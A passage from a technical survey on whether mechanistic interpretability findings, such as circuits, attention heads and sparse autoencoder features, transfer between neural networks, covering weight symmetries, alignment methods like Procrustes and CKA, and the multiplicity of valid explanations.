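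Whether GPT-2 and Pythia solve IOI by the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat the circuits in the two families as different, citing Tigges and colleagues. At a coarser level, both families detect the repeated name and copy the other name. These descriptions are compatible, so a claim about transfer has to specify which level it concerns.

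### Trott's five axes

Neurophysiologists face a version of this problem whenever they classify cells in different animals. Trott points out that they still make general statements about types of cell, despite the variation found in studies such as the 2004 lobster simulations. They do so by comparing the cells' gene expression, function, activity over time and connections. Trott proposes five similar axes along which a finding about one language model might hold for another:

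- **Functional:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Induction heads are similar across models on most of these axes. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, where they emerge at similar times in training, occupy similar relative depths and depend on heads that attend to the previous token. The functional axis corresponds to component roles on the ladder, and the relational axis to the circuit graph. Timing and position have no level on the ladder, because two networks could have identical circuits at different depths or learn them at different times. In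 Trott's view, only functional agreement is necessary for two circuits to count as the same, but agreement on the other axes makes the identification more credible.

To try out the framework, Trott measured heads that attend to the previous token. The experiment covered nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), a total of 36 training runs. At 16 points in each run, Trott gave the model sentences from ten English stories and calculated a score for every head:

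$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention from token $i$ that goes to the previous token. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1. For each model at each point, Trott recorded the highest score of any head.

In all four model sizes, the highest score began to climb at around step 1,000, after the model had seen about two billion tokens. One smooth curve, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 runs ($R^2 = 0.95$). The curve placed the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. The average correlation over training was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models still tended to start earlier, climb more steeply and reach a higher peak.

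These figures are easier to reach than they look, because most of the variation in the data is the difference between low scores early in training and high scores later. Any group of models that made this transition at roughly the same time would fit a common curve well. The measurements were also sparse after the onset began, since 12 of the 16 were taken at or before step 1,000 and only four in the remaining 142,000 steps. The experiment is good evidence that the heads appear within the same fourfold range of training steps, but it could miss finer differences in timing.

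The heads' position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across the four model sizes, there was some evidence that previous-token attention peaked in the middle layers, and later layers paid less attention to the previous token on average. The claim that previous-token attention emerges near step 1,000 therefore held across seeds, but the claim that the previous-token head is in layer 3 did not.

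The experiment did not test the heads' function. Trott notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a previous-token head, since a head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use. In the IOI circuit, these heads matter because Induction Heads use what they copy, which Wang and colleagues established by intervening on the network. The experiment included no ablations or interchange interventions in the 36 Pythia runs, so it is unknown whether the heads play the same causal role in each run, the only kind of agreement Trott considers essential.

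This was also meant to be an easy case. Attending to the previous token is simple and useful for almost any text, and the models shared their training data and basic design. Trott argues that if interpretations generalize at all, they should do so here. More complicated mechanisms may have more possible implementations, so the result gives little reason to expect them to be as consistent.

Trott argues that this would matter even if automated tools could analyze every new network from scratch. Researchers would then have descriptions of many individual networks, but they would still need a vocabulary for how those networks agree and differ.

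### Multiple realization

Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases in which different physical structures have the same higher-level property. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock both keep time, for example. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used the idea to argue that pain cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state, since animals with very different nervous systems can feel it. The idea also supports the hope that neural networks with different weights can implement the same algorithm. But if the description is coarse enough, almost any two successful networks count as having the same mechanism. For example, "identifies the indirect object" describes both GPT-2 small and a program that looks up the answer in a table.

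Sun and Toneva make this trade-off precise. They call any circuit that fits an interpretation $A$ an implementation of it. Whether a circuit fits depends on $\Pi$, the set of permitted ways to match the variables in the interpretation to parts of the circuit. They then measure how far apart two implementations can be:

$$\kappa = \sup_{F,\,F'} d(F, F')$$

Here $F$ and $F'$ range over all the implementations of $A$, $d$ is a distance between their internal activations, and $\sup$ is the largest distance (strictly, the least upper bound). If the interpretation repeats the whole circuit and only one matching is permitted, the circuit is the only implementation and $\kappa$ is zero. The interpretation is then exact but will not transfer to a network with different weights. If the interpretation is a single step from input to output, it transfers to every circuit with the right outputs because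 it contains no information about how they are computed, and $\kappa$ is as large as it can be.

Adding detail to the interpretation is not enough to solve the problem. Sun and Toneva cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, even a detailed interpretation fits any circuit with the right outputs if the matching between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A claim that two networks share an algorithm must therefore state the algorithm and limit how it can be matched to each network.

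Between these extremes, several levels of description can be reasonable for the same networks. Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must include all ten. Depending on the level of description, these networks have one mechanism, two or six. The division into two is informative because a network that sorts should contain the sorted list at some intermediate stage, which an interchange intervention could test for, while a network that looks for duplicates need not.

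A useful level of description must likewise predict something beyond the behavior the networks already share. "The network outputs the name that is not repeated" is true of every network that does well on IOI, so finding it true of another one adds nothing. A more useful claim, because it could have been false, is that swapping the outputs of at most three heads at the last token usually switches the answer. If "usually" means more than 90% of the time, this holds for all six models He and colleagues tested. The same claim with at most two heads fails for OpenAI's original model.

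Researchers also need to choose the level of description before they compare the networks. Otherwise they can explain away any difference by switching to a coarser description, and no result could count against universality. A dispute about modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, illustrates the risk. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that small networks had learned entirely different circuits for this task from the same data. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the networks by the shape of their activations and argues that, at this level, they are not a counterexample to universality.

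Changing the description after the fact can be a legitimate discovery if the new description leads to predictions that could fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) criticizes the universality hypothesis for lacking an operational definition and proposes that features match across seeds only after the activation space is rotated. If so, tools that work on activations, such as SAEs, should transfer between seeds once researchers apply the rotation, and should transfer better than tools that work on individual weights. An SAE that failed on the second network after the best available rotation would be evidence against the proposal.

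## Differences that disappear after a change of coordinates

Rotating a network's activations and adjusting its weights to compensate can change nearly every weight without changing the network's outputs. Networks from two training runs might therefore differ partly in the coordinates they use. Researchers have to remove these differences before they can tell whether the networks compute something in different ways.

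### Why raw weights cannot be compared

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Suppose it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

The first unit's input and output weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. Only the first unit is active when $x$ is positive, and only the second when $x$ is negative. The output is $x$ in both cases.

Swapping the two units gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1). The network still computes $x$, because the order of a sum doesn't matter, but every weight has changed sign. A weight-by-weight comparison would make the two networks look like opposites. Averaging the two networks' weights gives zero for every weight, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

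Larger networks have far more equivalent versions. The 12 heads in a single layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Some changes to the size of weights also leave the function unchanged. For any positive number $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so doubling a unit's input weight and halving its output weight has no effect.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe a broader freedom inside each attention head. A head decides where to attend by using a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, but only their product matters. For any invertible matrix $M$,

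$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

Some position encodings restrict the choice of $M$. Even so, a single query weight means little by itself, and comparisons of two heads should use the product of the query and key matrices.

### Rotating the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream can also be changed. Let $G$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. One can replace every stream vector $h$ with $hG$ by changing each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream to $WG$, and each matrix $W$ that reads from it to $G^\top W$. The heads and neurons then receive the same numbers as before.

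Normalization layers limit which changes are possible. Most transformers normalize the stream before each sublayer reads it, and many use RMSNorm, which in its simplest form is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Take $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. A quarter turn gives (−4, 3), also of length 5, so the normalization divides by the same number. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4), whose length is about 7.2. No fixed adjustment to the next matrix can compensate for this, because the length of each vector changes by a different factor. As Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling remain. The angles between directions in the stream are therefore a real property of the network, while the individual coordinates are arbitrary.

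In practice, a normalization layer also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if these gains differ and remain in the layer, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs without changing the network's function. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the signs can only be flipped all together. Moving the gains into the neighboring weight matrices leaves the function unchanged and allows any rotation again. With LayerNorm, this works once the residual stream has been centered.

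Transfer can fail if the signs are wrong. Sweeney reordered and sign-flipped the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and then carried over an adapter, a set of extra weights trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The adapter was 94.5% accurate in the original model. In the altered model, it was 94.4% accurate when Sweeney translated both the order and the signs, but 52.3% accurate when he translated only the order, which was no better than using no adapter.

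### Matching units

Li and colleagues paired units by the correlation of their activations in 2015. Git Re-Basin, a method that Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2022, can pair them by their weights instead. It keeps one network fixed and, within each layer, scores every pair of units, one from each network, by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Reordering one layer changes the incoming weights of the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairings stop changing. In the two-unit example, it would undo the swap, and the average would again compute $x$.

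Matching two networks by reordering their units accounts only for differences in order, and it gives every unit a partner even if nothing in the other network does the same job. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their coordinates. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained separately, no reordering of coordinates with sign flips matched the residual stream as a whole on new data.

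Li and Shen tested matching by blending the weights of independently trained networks in different proportions. Their measure, the loss barrier, is the highest loss of any blend minus the average loss of the two original networks. Weight matching lowered the barrier from 6.28 to 6.04 for Pythia-160M but raised it from 4.99 to 5.65 for Pythia-410M. Their weight matching included rotations, so the poor results don't simply come from leaving rotations out. Similar weights are apparently a bad guide to which versions of two networks blend well.

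Learned matching chooses the rotations by gradient descent on the loss of the blends themselves. The method from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) lowered the Pythia-160M barrier to 0.39, and adjusting both networks at once lowered it to 0.18. Since these adjustments preserve each network's function, much of the original barrier came from mismatched coordinates. But a blend can have a low loss even if some heads have no counterpart that does the same job. The barrier was also much higher for OLMo-7B, a model from another family, than for Pythia-6.9B.

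### Comparing activations

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation between two sets of activations. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations in matrices $A$ and $B$, with one row per token position and one column per dimension. After subtracting each column's mean, they solve

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I} \lVert AO - B\rVert_F^2$$

where the norm adds up the squared differences between all corresponding entries. The solution is exact. A singular value decomposition factors $A^{\top}B$ into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and the best rotation is $R = UV^{\top}$.

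Procrustes alignment removes differences due to rotation and reflection, but not stretching. However, it returns a best rotation for any two matrices, even unrelated ones. When Murphy and Brostow compared vectors for the same words in different language models, the Procrustes similarity was 0.77, but it was still 0.40 after they shuffled the words. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so it can also fit chance patterns in the sample, which researchers can check for by testing the rotation on new inputs. Because the fit minimizes squared error, it depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. A feature that varies little can remain misaligned even if the network relies on it.

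Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations without finding a map between them. For each network, one computes the inner product between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives the tables $K = AA^{\top}$ and $L = BB^{\top}$. With the activations centered as before,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A score of 1 means that the two networks have the same pattern of similarities among inputs. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, and it can compare networks of different widths.

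A high CKA score does not necessarily reflect anything the networks learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained baseline. Using few inputs also inflates CKA, although a debiased version corrects for this. CKA also provides no map between the two networks, so researchers cannot use it to transfer a feature to the second network and test what it does there.

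### Tensor similarity

The results of both methods depend on the chosen inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes tensor similarity, a comparison that uses only the weights. It works for networks whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. A bilinear layer, for instance, multiplies the input by two different matrices and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Swapping the two matrices changes the weights but not the function, because the order in which two numbers are multiplied doesn't affect their product.

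The method removes such differences by treating the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and combining equivalent terms, such as $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$. Tensor similarity is a form of cosine similarity between the two sets of coefficients. It equals 1 exactly when the two functions are the same up to a positive factor.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained a digit classifier to output "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. They then measured how sharply each method separated versions of the network saved before the backdoor was introduced from versions saved after. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, while tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted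 to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the highest separation, 0.62, but that test requires already knowing the trigger.

The method does not apply to GPT-2 or Pythia, because standard attention and activation functions are not polynomials. It also compares functions rather than the steps that compute them. Two networks would score 1 if their outputs always agreed, even if one sorted a list and the other looked for duplicates. Researchers would have to apply the method to parts of the networks to find the difference.

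### SAE features across models

SAEs let researchers compare features that people can label. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues paired SAE features from different language models by correlating their activations, and found that the paired features had similar geometry. A feature without a partner is weaker evidence that the models differ, because even SAEs trained separately on the same model do not recover all the same features.

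Some recent projects avoid this problem by training one SAE for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to translate each model's activations into a shared space, where a single SAE describes each activation with 32 of its 32,768 features. For the same input, the active features of any two models had a Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features active in either) of about 0.6, or about 24 shared features out of 32. Pairs that included OLMo overlapped just as much, although the SAE was not trained on OLMo. This agreement shows that a common description is possible, but it is weaker evidence that each model uses the features in the same way, because the adapters help create the agreement.

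*SharedSAE* (2026) found that one label fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 shared features it checked. Steering with the same feature (adding its direction to the activations) pushed every model toward the same concept, but the effects on the models' outputs were far from identical, and features that detected particular tokens did not steer the models at all. The paper describes this as partial alignment and does not claim that the features are causally equivalent.

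### The rotation hypothesis

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the rotation needed to match features between training runs with different random seeds is essentially random. McCann tested this on nine Pythia-70M runs and on several runs of a bracket-matching transformer with about 104,000 parameters.

McCann trained an SAE on each run and compared the decoder directions, which an SAE uses to rebuild activations. In the middle layers of Pythia, at least 98% of the features had a match in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.5. McCann then applied one run's SAE to another run's activations and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. The average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in every layer after the first few. After a Procrustes rotation,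 the average rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In the bracket-matching network, the SAE also reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A good score may mean only that the rotated activations vary in the right directions and amounts. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after. The rotation helps, but many features still behave differently.

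The 98% figure is also puzzling, because if a random rotation separates two runs, their decoder directions should not match until that rotation is undone. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2, but the average best match was above 0.9. The SAEs might have started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them, but the paper does not report how McCann initialized them. Until someone settles this, the decoder match is poor evidence that the runs share features.

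The rotation did not make the networks' internal organization match either. In the bracket-matching networks, McCann aligned pairs of runs, then used one run in each pair to predict how much removing each of ten components would harm the other. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the preset target of 0.99. The weights also did not match after alignment, even though these runs shared their input and output weights.

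In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks for scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random and notes that no one has tested the account on models with 10 billion parameters or more. The experiments took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card, and the code is public, so they should be easy to replicate. McCann also predicts better steering after a rotation, but the paper's steering experiments mainly showed that uncorrected vectors transfer badly.

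Murphy and Brostow have since tested a version of that prediction on much larger models, though they compared model families rather than seeds. For each word, they calculated the direction in the residual stream that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. They then compared how steering with the rotated direction and with the receiving model's own direction changed the probabilities of other words. In late layers, the two sets of changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best unrestricted linear map and about zero for shuffled words. A rotation therefore captures most of what any linear map can transfer. The rotated models are still not identical, however, and the directions describe average effects on the output across many contexts, not the intermediate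 steps of a circuit.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, expected networks to converge as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. To test this, they gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, then checked whether both kinds of model had the same items as neighbors. For item $i$, the score is

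$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)$ are the $k$ items closest to $i$ in models $a$ and $b$. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia and $k = 10$, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this sample is too small to test for more than coarse similarity. If a collection contains only a few cars, they will be neighbors of another car in both models. In a larger collection, the car's nearest neighbors may be cars in the same pose in the vision model, but captions about the same make in the language model. For one pair of models, the average score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop.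 Agreement between images and text stayed stable when the neighborhood grew with the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between language ability and agreement with vision models weakened for newer models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovered the link by using more informative captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.66 with detailed captions and 0.59 with the same captions shortened to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with mathematical reasoning. Agreement between text and image models reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

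Apparent convergence also depends on the similarity measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" view that limits the convergence to local neighborhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report that correcting the scores for chance removes most of the growth in CKA with model size, while neighbor overlap still grows.

Murphy and Brostow's rotations also work to a degree between language and vision. They rotated a direction from language models into image classifiers that had never been trained on text, and it raised the score of the intended class. The effect was 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction, and about two-thirds of it also applied to closely related classes. Like the neighbor tests, this supports a partly shared map of concepts, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether one language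 model's Name Mover Heads exist in another.

### Symmetry and degeneracy

Networks related by a symmetry are not degenerate in the neuroscientists' sense. If the first hidden unit is removed from each version of the two-unit network, the original computes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and the swapped version computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The results differ only because the first unit of one network is the second unit of the other, and removing corresponding units has the same effect in both. An interpretation of one network therefore transfers completely once its labels are changed. In the crabs, conductances differ even between neurons that researchers know correspond. Relabeling can't remove that difference, and a change such as warming can expose it.

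Machine-learning researchers also use "degeneracy" for directions in which the weights can change with little or no effect on the loss, as Jesse Hoogland and colleagues do in *Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers*. Some symmetries produce such directions. For example, increasing a ReLU unit's input weight while reducing its output weight in proportion leaves the loss unchanged. Such flatness is a property of the loss around a set of weights, and finding it does not show that two networks have different mechanisms.

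Aligned representations do not establish that two networks have the same mechanism, either. For example, two networks could add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and keep all three in the residual stream. One also stores $a + b$ and later adds $c$, while the other stores $b + c$ and later adds $a$. A linear map can turn either stream into the other exactly, because both sums are linear functions of the three numbers that both streams contain. An interchange intervention would distinguish the networks, since replacing the stored $a + b$ changes the first network's answer, and the second network does not compute $a + b$ as an intermediate step.

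## Several valid explanations of a single network

Two networks can also appear to differ because of the method used to study them. Suppose a circuit-finding method returns one circuit for each of two GPT-2 copies, and the circuits share only a third of their connections. This difference is not evidence that the copies work differently if the method returns circuits that differ just as much when run twice on one copy.

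Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine its value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. Whether a network has a unique best explanation depends on which experiments count as evidence, which kinds of explanation researchers allow and how they score them. If several explanations tie for the best score, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

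### A small Boolean example

XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.5.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

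The obvious interpretation is that $h_1$ computes OR, $h_2$ computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". The output can also be read as "exactly one of OR and AND", because the two rules disagree only when AND is true and OR is false, which no input can produce. A unit's label can also be ambiguous. $h_1$ takes three values, so it matches OR with a threshold between 0 and 1, and AND with a threshold between 1 and 2. The AND label fails here because both units would then compute AND, which isn't enough to determine the output, but it could work in a larger network where other units provide the missing information.

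A network can also contain several working circuits. Suppose we add a third unit, $h_3$, identical to $h_1$, and change the output to $y = h_1 + h_3 - 4h_2$. The answers stay correct if we remove either $h_1$ or $h_3$, so there are three working circuits, counting the full network.

Several algorithms can also fit the same network. XOR can be described as "OR but not AND" or as "neither AND nor NOR", where NOR means that both inputs are 0. A unit that is high for OR is low for NOR, so an interchange intervention that supports one version also supports the other. Finally, one algorithm can have several valid locations. If a second layer passes on the value of $h_1$ unchanged, swapping that value in either layer has the same effect.

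### Exhaustive searches of tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for all four kinds of multiplicity in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They first tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent assignments of logic gates to neurons.

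They then tried the reverse strategy, which starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Both algorithms they tested passed perfectly, and there were 159 valid ways to map their variables onto neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The counts for the first strategy are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

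The explanations are less varied than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas for XOR on another XOR network of the same size, and four matched. All four start from AND and OR or their negations. Two are the rewritten pair described above, and the other two add a step that changes nothing. The gate assignments vary more. In one circuit, for example, the same neuron can be read as NOR or NAND (not both inputs 1), depending on the cutoff between low and high.

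It is unclear how these numbers carry over to language models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once (up to four) had fewer explanations than those that learned one, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, but they are also far larger. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not limited to networks with two binary inputs.

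### Many circuits for copying a word

No one can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search for circuits and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word.

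The researchers kept the task the same and varied how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and drew three datasets for each. For every dataset, the search method ACDC started from the full model and removed connections that barely affected its output. This produced 75 circuits.

The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. In the smallest model, the averages were 0.795 and 0.763. Word frequency had a small, statistically reliable effect on which connections the search kept, but even repeated searches within the same band differed a great deal.

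If the connections found only for rare words did something specific to rare words, they should help less with common ones. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, the common core, and added those specific to one condition. This raised accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the condition the added connections came from. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuits.

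They also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorized table, depending on the first token. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

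The circuits for different word frequencies were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words, possibly because these circuits were smaller. Circuits with similar accuracy may also make different mistakes. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Average accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%, so unrelated errors would have produced agreement of about 79% to 92%. The interchange interventions are therefore better evidence for a common mechanism than the circuits' similar accuracy.

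### When the analysis changes

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same search method throughout, whereas Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analyzed GPT-2 small on the IOI task in many different ways. Mahale varied choices including the search method, the type of ablation and the score, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Even their rough location varied, and Mahale classified 48% as mainly in early layers and 44% as mainly in late layers.

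These circuits also made nearly unrelated errors, with a kappa of 0.015. But a third of them had only ten connections, and at some circuit sizes accuracy was as low as 51%, about chance for a choice between two names. Many are therefore poor explanations, not equally good alternatives. This is still a problem for comparisons between networks, because two research teams could choose different published settings and mistake the effect of those settings for a difference between their models.

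Even with fixed settings, replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially (*Certified Circuits*, 2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the sampled inputs and the selection procedure as well as on the model.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Features have the same problem as circuits. An SAE has its own random seed, separate from the language model's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on activations from one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs each had 32,768 features, received the same data in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights.

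The researchers paired the features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions, which the SAE uses to detect features. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

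The unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but not all were noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. A single SAE therefore misses some meaningful features.

The share depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with older ReLU SAEs than with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier researchers had reported that more than 90% of features recurred in smaller ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

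Using the same SAE seed can make features look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose cite as an example an earlier project that matched features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs that all started from one seed. A shared seed may also explain McCann's close decoder matches between Pythia runs.

### Backup components

Some of the valid explanations exist because the network itself has redundant parts. GPT-2 small, for example, has Backup Name Mover Heads that take over after an ablation. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. Unlike these backups, the duplicate unit $h_3$ in the XOR example is always active.

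Both kinds of spare component can mislead a method that ablates one component at a time. Removing either $h_1$ or $h_3$ changes no answers, so each looks unimportant, but the network fails if we remove both. Backups can also create a false difference between networks. Suppose two models normally rely on name movers, but only one has backups. The name movers would look dispensable in the model with backups and essential in the other. Researchers could discover the reason by ablating groups of heads together, although the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of heads.

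### The within-network baseline

When two circuits differ, there are at least three possible reasons, which need different tests.

| Reason | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Degeneracy inside one network | different parts can do the same job | disable each part and check whether the others are enough |
| Degeneracy between networks | each network does the job with different parts | run the same tests on both networks, several times each |
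| Unstable measurement | the method's answer changes although the network does not | repeat the analysis with new prompts, seeds and settings |

An experiment can establish one of these without the others. Méloux and colleagues showed that many subnetworks can compute XOR in isolation, but not that the full network uses each of them as a separate route. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their search was unstable and that several circuits were sufficient, but they do not claim to have shown that the models contain several independent pathways. Showing that would require ablating the alternatives.

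To tell whether two networks differ, researchers need to know how much their results vary for one network. They can run the method several times on each network and calculate

$$\Delta = \bar d_{\text{between}} - \bar d_{\text{within}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{between}}$ is the average difference between results from different networks and $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average difference between repeated results from the same one. For example, suppose circuits from two retrained copies of Pythia-1.4B had an overlap of 0.38 after researchers matched up their heads. This would sound low, but repeated searches of the single Pythia-1.4B model on the copying task gave about the same figure. Sun and Toneva build a similar baseline into their test of whether two models share an interpretation, by comparing each model with altered versions of itself as well as with the other model.

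The repeated runs should vary everything that could differ between the two analyses. If two teams used different prompts, a baseline from a single set of prompts would be too small. Exceeding the baseline is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. The frequency bands exceeded it by 0.013 to 0.032 in overlap, but they differed little in the functional tests. A small baseline also doesn't prove that a method is right, since a method can be wrong in the same way every time.

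### Stricter criteria and coarser descriptions

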